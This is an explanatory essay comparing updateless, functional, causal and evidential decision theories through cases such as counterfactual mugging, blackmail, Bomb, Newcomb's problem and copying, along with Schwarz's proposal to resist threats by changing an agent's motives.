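The best-known test of UDT is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows the coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the $100.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
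|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that follows UDT pays. The predictor doesn't have to be very good for paying to be the better policy. If he is equally accurate about payers and refusers, his accuracy only has to exceed 50.5%.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, although both would earlier have wanted to be agents that pay. They change their minds at different times. Suppose the predictor scans the agent before the coin toss and bases his prediction on the scan. LessWrong notes that a CDT agent would promise to pay if asked before the scan, because the promise would affect the scan's result. After the scan it would refuse, even before the coin lands. An EDT agent would still promise at that point, and would stop wanting to pay only when it saw tails.

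Either agent might pay after all if it suspected it was the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates the request for $100 only when the coin has landed heads. An agent that sees tails is then as likely to be the simulation as the real agent, and paying is again worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This requires the simulated agent to care how much money the real agent gets, as with Neal's simulated participant in Newcomb's problem.

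Without that suspicion, the agent gives up $100 knowing it will get nothing back. It is like the insurer's customer in December, who pays the premium although there was no fire. A defender of UDT will say that only someone who pays on tails can collect the $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, that is a good reason to want to be someone who pays. After the toss, it is a reason to pay only if the agent still cares about the case that the coin ruled out.

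### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach many of the same verdicts by a different argument. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and have the agent ask which output of that function would have the best results. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, though neither causes the other's answer. In the same way, a predictor's accurate model of the agent will produce the same decision as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

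In the version Soares and Levinstein give, an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) picks the act a for which this sum, taken over the possible states of the world s, is highest:

Σ P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" means the agent imagines changing one thing, lets everything that depends on it change too, and holds the rest fixed. A CDT agent imagines changing its act, while an FDT agent follows Soares and Levinstein's slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." It imagines changing the result of its decision procedure, so the predictions of anyone who runs or models that procedure change as well.

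FDT and UDT treat correlations differently. If a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, an FDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke, because the gene contains no model of the agent's reasoning and would be present whatever the output of the agent's decision procedure. UDT is closer to EDT because a UDT agent conditions on following a policy, so it has to consider whether following a policy of smoking would be evidence of the gene.

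The other difference is that FDT, as usually written, ranks acts while UDT ranks policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version also ranks policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term, left vague partly on purpose, and UDT as the more concrete theory.

Both theories do well in a case adapted from Parfit in which CDT and EDT fail. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she can predict with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker will pay. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying, and an EDT agent considers keeping the money better news than paying. The driver can foresee this, so she leaves either agent behind. A policy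 of paying loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for a policy of not paying.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if he expects the agent to see it and still leave the $1,000 in the other box. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would leave the $1,000, attribute the difference to framing, and perhaps to the thought that cheating someone who has saved your life is wrong.

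### Meacham's rule

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) reaches much the same conclusion without appealing to copies or algorithms. It starts from a case devised by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Taking any single piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she gains by taking it. She reasons this way about every piece, takes them all, and ends up with a utility of −9.

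If Eve could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that her inability to bind herself is at fault, not her decision rule. Meacham thinks this amounts to saying that she would be all right in some other situation. This would be a fair defense of her rule if every rule led an unbound Eve to disaster, but some don't. He describes one under which an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. The agent compares whole strategies by her initial probabilities and utilities, with the same kind of sum as in UDT. He called this "committal" decision theory in the draft and "cohesive" decision theory in the 2010 published version.

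The rule has an evidential form and a causal form. If Newcomb's predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no commitment the agent could ever have made would affect it, so an agent following the causal form still takes both boxes. An FDT agent takes one box, because even a forecast made before the agent's birth depends on the agent's procedure.

Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, who needs willpower and a plan she once made, Meacham's agent only needs to work out what she would have planned. Meacham suggests that her initial probabilities could be the first ones she ever had, the ones she ought to have had with no evidence, or those of an ideal person in her place. He also describes a variant that combines her best guess at her initial probabilities with her present utilities. A woman of sixty who followed this variant wouldn't be tied to what she wanted at twenty, but she would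 still have to disregard much of what she has learned when she compares strategies.

Meacham admits that ranking strategies by how well they would go if carried out has a drawback. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar would do best by going there and not drinking, so under this rule she should go, even though she expects to drink once she arrives. A sophisticated chooser would take that expectation into account and stay at home.

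### The arithmetic of blackmail

A blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 worth of damage otherwise. He threatens only people he predicts will pay, his predictions are right with probability p, and he always carries out his threats. Someone who would pay is threatened with probability p, so a policy of paying costs $100p on average. Someone who would refuse is threatened only when he predicts wrongly, so a policy of refusing costs $1,000(1 − p) on average.

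| Accuracy of the blackmailer | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 | $200 |
| 91% | $91 | $90 |
| 99% | $99 | $10 |

Refusing is the better policy when the blackmailer's accuracy, p, is greater than 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.91. A CDT or EDT agent pays regardless of p, because once the threat has arrived, paying loses $100 and refusing loses $1,000. A UDT agent refuses a 99% accurate blackmailer and loses the full $1,000 in the rare case where he wrongly predicts that it will pay.

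Parfit's householder had to take a drug to make himself useless as a target. An agent that chooses policies gets the same protection from the way it ordinarily makes decisions, but this protection is weaker than proponents suggest when they talk of resisting extortion. Refusing is better only if p, the probability that the blackmailer predicts the agent correctly, is greater than the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the demand. If the damage were $1,000,000, the blackmailer would have to be right more than 99.99% of the time for refusing to be better. No human blackmailer judges people that well, so a UDT agent with these options would pay him. The calculation also assumes that the blackmailer uses his prediction to decide whether to make a threat. The result would be different if he had already committed to threatening everyone.

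The same reasoning can lead an agent to make threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $100 and revenge costs her another $300. If there is an 80% chance that Bob would steal from a forgiving Alice and a 5% chance that he would steal from a vengeful one, forgiveness costs her $80 on average and vengeance costs 0.05 × $400 = $20. So she adopts the policy of revenge, and if Bob does steal, she carries it out despite the extra cost. Standard game theory rules out such strategies by requiring players to choose well from every point in the game onwards, much as Gustafsson's separability does for a single agent.

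### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

A CDT agent that would pay to bind itself before a predictor examines it will also change its own decision rule if it can, but only for predictions that haven't been made yet. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious flaw in CDT because they would call a decision procedure "rational" only if our best theory of choice tells us to keep using it. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that being inconsistent over time can be rational.

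By contrast, a UDT agent already follows the policy that is best by its prior, and an edit could only give it a different one. It doesn't need to foresee each predictor and bind itself in time, or pay anyone to enforce its commitments. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act never expects to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the two transparent boxes, just as the homeowner would pay to have her post burned unread. According to LessWrong, the argument also matters in practice because an AI system with inconsistent plans has an incentive to modify itself, and such modifications are risky.

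The argument assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, or would do, and not to how it decides. If someone rewarded agents for not using UDT, a UDT agent would want to be edited too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour. MacAskill complains that they can't say exactly which problems are fair. He also disputes their argument that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. He says it depends on where she lives, because in a world that burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory.

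Demski's version of the claim is narrower and easier to defend. He says that UDT gets the highest expected utility, judged by the agent's own prior, in single-agent problems that can be drawn as a tree of choices and chance events. Nobody disputes this, since it follows almost directly from the definition of UDT, but people do dispute whether it matters. Schwarz thinks the main intuition behind FDT is that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. He rejects this, and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even when they are transparent.

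### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the woman would take the right box and that the bomb was therefore in the left one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The woman is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

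A CDT or EDT agent pays the $100 to take the right box. On MacAskill's reading of FDT, the woman takes the left box. If her procedure output "left", the simulation would have too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. By the prior probabilities, a policy of taking the left box gives her a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking the right box costs $100 for certain. The left-box policy is better unless she thinks burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

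MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. FDT violates this principle because the woman can see the bomb, so she is certain of the outcomes, and FDT still tells her to choose the worse one. He finds this recommendation much less plausible than the worst results of CDT or EDT.

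Wei Dai points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it took that box, and the woman can follow the policy "left if it is empty, right if there is a bomb". The bomb must then be the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion, and under UDT the woman pays the $100. The problem arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. Wei Dai concedes that a version of the objection then works, at least against applying UDT to human beings, who may care about themselves in a way that the theory leaves out.

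Demski defends the verdict itself. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to explain how agents end up in it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across that whole process. Almost nobody with a policy of taking the left box will find a bomb there. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also bases its defence on the link between the woman's choice and the predictor's model of her.

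This is the same calculation as in the blackmail case, with a far better predictor. Suppose a criminal encrypts a company's files only if he expects it to pay $100 to get them back. A policy of never paying seems sensible, even though he will occasionally misjudge a company and destroy its files. Someone who accepts that policy purely on the arithmetic has no obvious reason to reject it when a misjudgment would kill someone instead. But a company that refuses to pay usually gains a reputation that protects it later, and MacAskill deliberately excluded this from his story, so the woman gains nothing later by taking the left box. Her policy saves $100 only when the predictor is right about her, and she can see that it was wrong this time.

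*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) proposes dropping the claim that she should take the left box because of decision theory. It keeps the same recommendations but bases them on a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. This makes the verdict easier to understand, since people do sometimes keep agreements even when the consequences for them are terrible. It also leaves her free to ask why she should give so much weight to a past self who wanted to save $100.

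### Supposing that one's own procedure gives a different answer

Even someone who accepts FDT's verdict on Bomb has to make sense of the reasoning behind it. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. A fixed function gives the same output for the same input by logical necessity, so the agent is supposing something impossible, like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Soares and Levinstein admit that there is no full theory of such suppositions, or of when two different procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

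Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they regard it as a technical problem. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor modelled the agent's actual procedure, and the agent would still have to imagine that model giving a different result.

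MacAskill thinks the difficulty goes deeper. When he tries to imagine a world where a truth of arithmetic is false, he gets either a world with utterly different laws of nature or one where every statement is true, because everything follows from a contradiction. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and leave it out where ours has one. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "negative" there, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". FDT would make a choice worth a million dollars depend on which reading we adopt.

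MacAskill adds that most predictors wouldn't need to model anyone's algorithm. Like Neal's predictor, they could go by types of people, such as Scottish or English. Soares and Levinstein accept that an FDT agent takes both boxes in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Readers persuaded by Neal will disagree, since he thinks it does depend on that. But many kinds of predictor fall between one that looks at eye colour and one that simulates thoughts, and FDT has to switch from two boxes to one somewhere in that range. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog combined the complaints in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations and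 that the ones it supposedly gives are extremely implausible.

UDT avoids these questions as long as someone else has drawn the tree and marked where each policy leads, which was all the homeowner's calculation needed. But a program that has to work out for itself which parts of the world depend on its policy needs probabilities for its own outputs before it has computed them. And if it can prove that it won't do something, it can no longer sensibly evaluate what would happen if it did. According to LessWrong, a full version of UDT needs a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, and nobody has properly formalised one.

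*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid impossible suppositions. Its agent treats the universe, including itself, as a program, and is unsure which program it is in and therefore which policy it is running. When it considers an act, it updates its beliefs about both, so it seems to the agent that it is choosing which universe it is in. This achieves some of what FDT was meant to achieve. But the paper describes the agent as a form of EDT that conditions on single acts, so the agent seems likely to pay when it receives the termite letter.

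Pragmatic FDT, a proposal from July 2026, has the agent look for usable matches between algorithms rather than settle whether two algorithms are really the same. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that match its own decision-making, by ordinary means such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs, or checking a predictor's record in randomised trials. For each match, it finds the policy that would be best if the other process also followed it, and allows for the chance that the match is an illusion. It adopts the best of these policies if doing so beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

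An agent in Newcomb's problem switches from taking both boxes to taking one when it finds a good enough match between its own decision process and the predictor's. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor simulated it, and that the opaque box is empty if he didn't. Taking one box is then worth $100,000 on average and taking both is worth $1,000, so it takes one. The match doesn't require the same symbols. A foreign calculator matches ours once someone relabels its answers, whatever its minus sign "really" means. But if the predictor asks only about nationality, there is no match, because nothing the agent decides could have changed where it was born, so it takes both boxes.

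As a result, two agents with the same beliefs about money and the same values may choose differently because one is better at finding matches. An agent that fails to recognise the seller's model of it will fall back on CDT and buy an empty box. An agent that can tell whether it is inside a simulation will take one box there and both boxes outside, and collect $1,001,000. Pragmatic FDT also fails against a predictor who rewards agents for choosing their second-best option. It doesn't remove the problem in Bomb either, because a perfect simulation of the woman is the clearest match she could find.

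## The case for keeping the ordinary decision rule and changing the motives

UDT and FDT protect an agent from blackmail by changing how it chooses. A designer could get similar protection by keeping causal decision theory (CDT) and changing what the agent wants. Schwarz defended this alternative in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

Schwarz thinks FDT gives terrible advice to someone who has already received a threat. In his example, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin the victim and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim knows that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because the victim can no longer avoid the threat, and paying $1 is much better than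 being ruined.

A reader correctly objected in 2022 that an FDT agent would pay such a small sum if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer is right more than 99.999% of the time. Schwarz answered that his point needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

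### Pride and concern for others

Schwarz accepts that refusing seems to have an advantage, and that similar situations probably came up often in human evolution. But he thinks evolution, or an engineer, could get that advantage by giving agents different motives.

Suppose again that a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 worth of damage. A CDT agent that cares only about money pays, but one that also has pride refuses if not submitting is worth more than $900 to it. A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten it. When threatened, the agent refuses because that is what it most wants to do, so it doesn't have to imagine its decision procedure giving a different answer or keep to a policy it would now like to drop.

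The designer would have to get both the strength and the kind of motive right. If the agent's pride is worth $950, the blackmailer can lower his demand to $40 and the agent will pay, because refusing would now cost $960 more than paying. It also matters whether the agent enjoys refusing or hates submitting. An agent that gets $1,500 worth of satisfaction from each refusal comes out $500 ahead whenever someone carries out a $1,000 threat against it, so it has a reason to provoke blackmailers. An agent that would suffer equally from submitting refuses just as firmly, but would rather not be threatened.

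Schwarz's other example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each spends 1 year in prison. If both confess, each spends 5. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other spends 10 years. When each cares only about her own sentence, both confess, because confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does. In a second version, Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, so she wants to minimise the total.

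| Total years in prison | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Schwarz calls silence the dominant option for Twinky, but it is only weakly dominant, because the total sentence is the same either way if the clone confesses. If she were certain the clone would confess, she would have no reason to stay silent. But weaker concern for the clone can be enough if she trusts it somewhat. If she counts a year of the clone's sentence as half as bad as a year of her own, she should stay silent as long as she thinks the clone is more than about 42% likely to do the same.

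The idea that motives can protect people in this way is older than FDT. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt work as commitments, because they lead people to act against their narrow interests in ways that others can recognise and expect. Schwarz recommends the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which uses evolutionary models to show how people who turn down unfair offers can survive, even though each refusal leaves them with less.

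### What the new motives cost

A proud agent refuses to pay even when its refusal could not have deterred anyone. Suppose giving in to a threat costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. Against a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay, and is right 99% of the time, a proud agent loses $89 less on average than an agent who pays. Against a mugger who threatens everyone, the proud agent loses $900 more. Pride therefore leaves an agent better off only if it meets more than ten of these blackmailers for every mugger.

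A UDT agent refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger if it can tell them apart. A designer could copy this behavior by making an agent resent only people who targeted it because they expected it to pay. But the more closely the agent's pride matches the UDT agent's policy, the more it looks like a decision rule written into the utility function. The reader who defended FDT in 2022 also objected that changing the utility function this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for judging decision theories.

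The objection works against anyone who cites the proud agent's success as evidence for CDT. As Bales pointed out, any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we can choose the utilities freely. But Schwarz only needs the proud agent to show that an agent can resist blackmail without adopting FDT. He doesn't need its success to vindicate CDT, because he doesn't think success settles which rule is rational.

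Concern for others also gives threateners a new target, as when Parfit's robber relied on a father's love for his children. Neither pride nor concern would stop a CDT agent from buying a box from the seller who predicts its choice. Schwarz grants that his agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

A case from the discussion under his post makes this less certain. Three pilots, who know they have the same data and reason alike, fly a plane by majority vote. If cosmic rays have harmed one of the pilots, the plane should land at the nearest airport, and otherwise it should fly on. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would be a sign that cosmic rays have harmed one of the three. So a CDT pilot votes to land. The other two reason the same way, and the plane lands even if nothing is wrong. An EDT pilot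 treats her own vote as evidence of how the others will vote, and votes to fly on. Schwarz called the result perplexing and noted that this seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up. New motives wouldn't obviously help, because the pilots already want the same thing.

Whether pride is a bigger change than UDT depends on what counts as keeping one's values. An agent that adopts UDT still ranks outcomes the same way. It would rather lose $100 than $1,000, but it refuses the blackmailer anyway. An agent that acquires pride changes its ranking, because it now prefers losing $1,000 with its pride intact to losing $100 without it, but it always does what it wants at the time. Someone who cares most about keeping the same goals should prefer UDT, while someone who dislikes acting against her present wishes should prefer pride.

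Most people may already have pride. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz suspects that Newcomb-like problems seem common only because philosophers describe people as if they cared about nothing except money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about their integrity and reputation, doing the right thing, and punishing those who make unfair offers. Under any of these decision rules, a hitchhiker who values keeping her word at more than $1,000 will pay the driver who saved her life.

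### Binding oneself instead

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, would leave both the decision rule and the motives unchanged. They think rational agents should welcome the capacity to bind themselves, and that those who fare badly without it suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

In a variation on the case where Eve loses Eden by taking every piece of Satan's apple, an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles decides for her. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others. If the advisers take finitely many pieces in total, his piece gives Eve more apple at no risk. If they take infinitely many, she will lose Eden anyway and might as well have the piece. So he takes it, and every other adviser does the same. Eve loses Eden, though no adviser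 has made a mistake.

The example also bears on Gustafsson's claim that an agent who wants the same thing at every step should be able to coordinate with itself. The advisers all want the same thing and still fail to coordinate, because none of them can affect what the others do. A defender of Gustafsson could reply that one person's successive choices are more closely connected than the advisers' choices are.

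Binding has to be very reliable to save Eve. If she only announces that she will stop after a million pieces, she can still take the next one, and she has a good reason to. Even if she had a one in ten million chance of lapsing at each later piece, independently of the others, she would be virtually certain to lapse infinitely often.

Schwarz has some sympathy with the view that ideally rational agents could bind themselves to a plan. He adds that an agent who had bound herself to one-boxing would not be choosing when she took the one box, because she would be carrying out her plan like an automaton. On his view, a rational person might end up taking one box, but nobody can rationally decide to do so.

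Meacham objects that this defence gives the agent options it doesn't have. He makes the same objection to an older defence, which says that a CDT agent who cannot settle on a choice only needs a coin to toss. He describes a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, who expects Death to be waiting in whichever city he goes to. Each time the man starts towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. After four hours, he has to hurry to the nearer city before nightfall, when jackals would eat him. Binding would prevent the four hours of turning back, but Meacham thinks a good decision rule should prevent them too.

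Meacham also argues that the appeal to binding helps EDT, even though Arntzenius and his co-authors are causal decision theorists. Arntzenius later devised a case in which CDT agents get richer than EDT agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. An EDT bettor always backs the Red Sox, because he would win more if told he will win and lose less if told he will lose. He can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT bettor ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

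But if an EDT bettor could bind himself in advance, he would back the Yankees too. So if we excuse a rule for every loss that binding would prevent, this case no longer counts against EDT. The excuse doesn't work as well for CDT, because a CDT agent's commitments can't affect a forecast that a Newcomb predictor made before the agent existed.

### One commitment for every case

An agent can bind itself against a particular predictor only if it anticipates that predictor. Commitment theory is meant to remove this limit. It recasts FDT's advice as loyalty to one's past self, so a person commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, even in situations she has never thought of. A supporter can accept that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice and that keeping the commitment will sometimes be irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has endorsed a narrower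 version, in which people commit to one-boxing in any Newcomb problem they might face.

A person might be able to make such a commitment, just as she can make herself get up early by deciding to the night before. But if the commitment works by making her care about loyalty to her past self, it has given her a new motive, and the proposal is close to Schwarz's. To take the left box in Bomb, she would have to care more about that loyalty than about escaping a slow and painful death.

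A CDT agent able to rewrite itself would adopt a rule other than FDT, because it values a change only for what the change will cause.

Suppose one predictor examines a CDT agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and a second predictor examines it on Wednesday. On Thursday each predictor offers it Newcomb's two boxes. Because the rewrite can affect Wednesday's forecast but not Monday's, the agent designs a successor that takes one box from Wednesday's predictor and both boxes from Monday's. Writers on AI call this successor "Son-of-CDT". If both forecasts are accurate, it collects $1,001,000. An FDT agent takes one box from each predictor and collects $2,000,000, because Monday's forecast also depended on its decision procedure.

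Defenders of FDT argue that others could also exploit Son-of-CDT, the successor a CDT agent would build. Suppose a CDT agent and another agent must agree on how to divide $10. The other agent has already simulated the CDT agent, concluded that anything it builds would accept a cent rather than nothing, and resolved to refuse any share below $9.99. The CDT agent sees that the other has already made this resolution, so it builds a successor that accepts the cent. It is unclear, though, how the other agent would recognise the successor, or why the CDT agent couldn't hide its history. The difference between Son-of-CDT and FDT also matters less for people, since hardly anyone has dealt with a predictor who simulated them before they made their commitment.

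In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. They find the proof unsatisfying because it assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in one calculation, and so never has to trust the judgement of a later self.

### Which agent does better

A reader's example, which Schwarz restated, shows how much the comparison between agents depends on when one makes it. On Monday, Alice pays Fred the agreed $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9. She convinces him that she had read about FDT before she paid him and worked out that an FDT agent would return the money. If she had expected him to keep everything, she would have paid him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9 and ends the week with $11 instead of $10. But on Friday he already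 has the $20, and he would be $9 better off if he kept it all.

Schwarz would judge a decision rule by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by this test. He agrees that it makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole lifetime to also consider which problems it is likely to face, and he concedes that, given the problems people actually face, FDT might serve an agent who cares only about itself better than CDT would. He denies, however, that this makes FDT's advice correct.

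He also doubts that one-boxers would do better in every world, and gives a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The transparent box again contains $1,000, but the predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone, including FDT agents, should take both boxes here. If her findings are always correct, the results are as follows.

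| What the agent does in Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge are equally likely, two-boxers average $500 more. Yudkowsky and Soares could call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, since they claim an advantage for FDT only in dilemmas where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that dilemma. Schwarz sees no reason to consider it less fair than Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor rewards one-boxers.

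UDT handles this case better than FDT's usual formulation, because a UDT agent can choose a single policy for both problems. If it thinks it is at least as likely to face the Revenge as the original, it will take both boxes in each. Newcomb's Revenge also meets the condition in Demski and colleagues' proof, since the results depend only on the agent's behaviour, even if some of that behaviour is in a different problem. The case shows that one-boxing is the best policy only if the agent expects to meet the right kind of predictor, but it doesn't show that UDT fails by its own standard.

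One reader replied that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, while hardly anyone rewards people for being the sort who would take both boxes. Schwarz answered that people have richer motives in everyday life, and that a trustworthy person who cares about deserving trust will act well under CDT too.

Schwarz's Procreation case raises a different difficulty. A man is deciding whether to have children, and is sure that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a happy life at 10, a miserable one at 2 and never having existed at 0. He thinks that if FDT recommended having no children, there is a 90% chance that he would never have been born, so that recommendation is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to him. A recommendation to have children is worth 2, so under FDT he has children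 and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place reasons that he already exists, so he chooses not to have children and is happy.

Some readers objected that the story is inconsistent, because the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way, so he would have had no reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that the man only has to believe that his choice and his father's were alike. Another weakness of the comparison is that the happy CDT agent may exist only because his father followed FDT. If the father had also followed CDT, he would have had no children, and there would be no son to count as a success. Comparing only the people who end up facing the choice can mislead, as with the homeowners who received the termite letter. But it is unclear whether someone who was never born has done badly.

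Some of these disputes persist because the two sides never say what "doing better" means. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines it as producing higher average utility when a policy-maker gets a whole population to follow one decision rule, perhaps through education. He proves that the best rule by this measure is what he calls personal decision theory, under which each person picks the act she expects to be best for her in particular. He defines CDT more narrowly than most philosophers do, as picking the act with the best average effect across the population. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, everyone smokes under this version of CDT, while under personal decision theory each person does what suits her.

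The theorem needs two strong assumptions: that everyone who follows personal decision theory knows exactly what each act would bring her, and that a rule affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. Given both, it is unsurprising that no rule does better than picking the best act. The second assumption also excludes most of the disputed cases, because a predictor or a selective blackmailer responds, before someone acts, to how she would choose.

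Sjölander shows what happens in Newcomb's problem when this assumption fails. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the transparent box but costs her an average of Δ × $1,000,000, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than 0.001. If the predictor uses only traits that the rule doesn't change, such as age, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the predictor can detect the rule itself, even slightly, EDT probably does better.

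This measure compares decision rules while keeping utility functions fixed, so it can't settle whether a designer should choose UDT or pride. When the indiscriminate mugger carries out his threat against a proud agent, the agent is $900 poorer than if it had paid. A designer who cares only about money will call this a failure, but the agent preferred this outcome to paying.

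## Whether an agent that chooses policies can still care about itself in particular

Unlike pride and concern for others, which change what an agent wants, UDT is supposed to change only how the agent chooses. But it conflicts with special concern for oneself, a motive that almost everyone has. *Where do selfish values come from?* (Wei Dai, 2011) and the discussion under it explain the conflict with an example about copying.

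Suppose a machine is about to copy Nora. Tomorrow two women with all her memories will wake up, and one of them will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Tonight Nora cares only about her own future, but both women seem to be her future, and she has no reason to favour either. So she wants whoever has the choice to give the other woman 2 units. But if the woman choosing is as selfish as Nora, she will take the 1 unit for herself, because the other copy is now somebody else.

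This makes Nora exploitable. Suppose a technician offers to bind tomorrow's chooser to giving, in exchange for 0.2 units from each copy. Nora expects the copies to get 1 unit in total if she refuses and 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 units if she accepts, so she accepts. Each copy would have been 0.2 units better off if she had refused and the chooser had given the 2 units away anyway.

Nora's selfishness is indexical, because it refers to "me", which means a different woman in each room. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They may think in exactly the same way, but if they live in different countries, they want different things. Nora's copies likewise wake up with the same selfish thought, but their goals conflict because each copy means herself.

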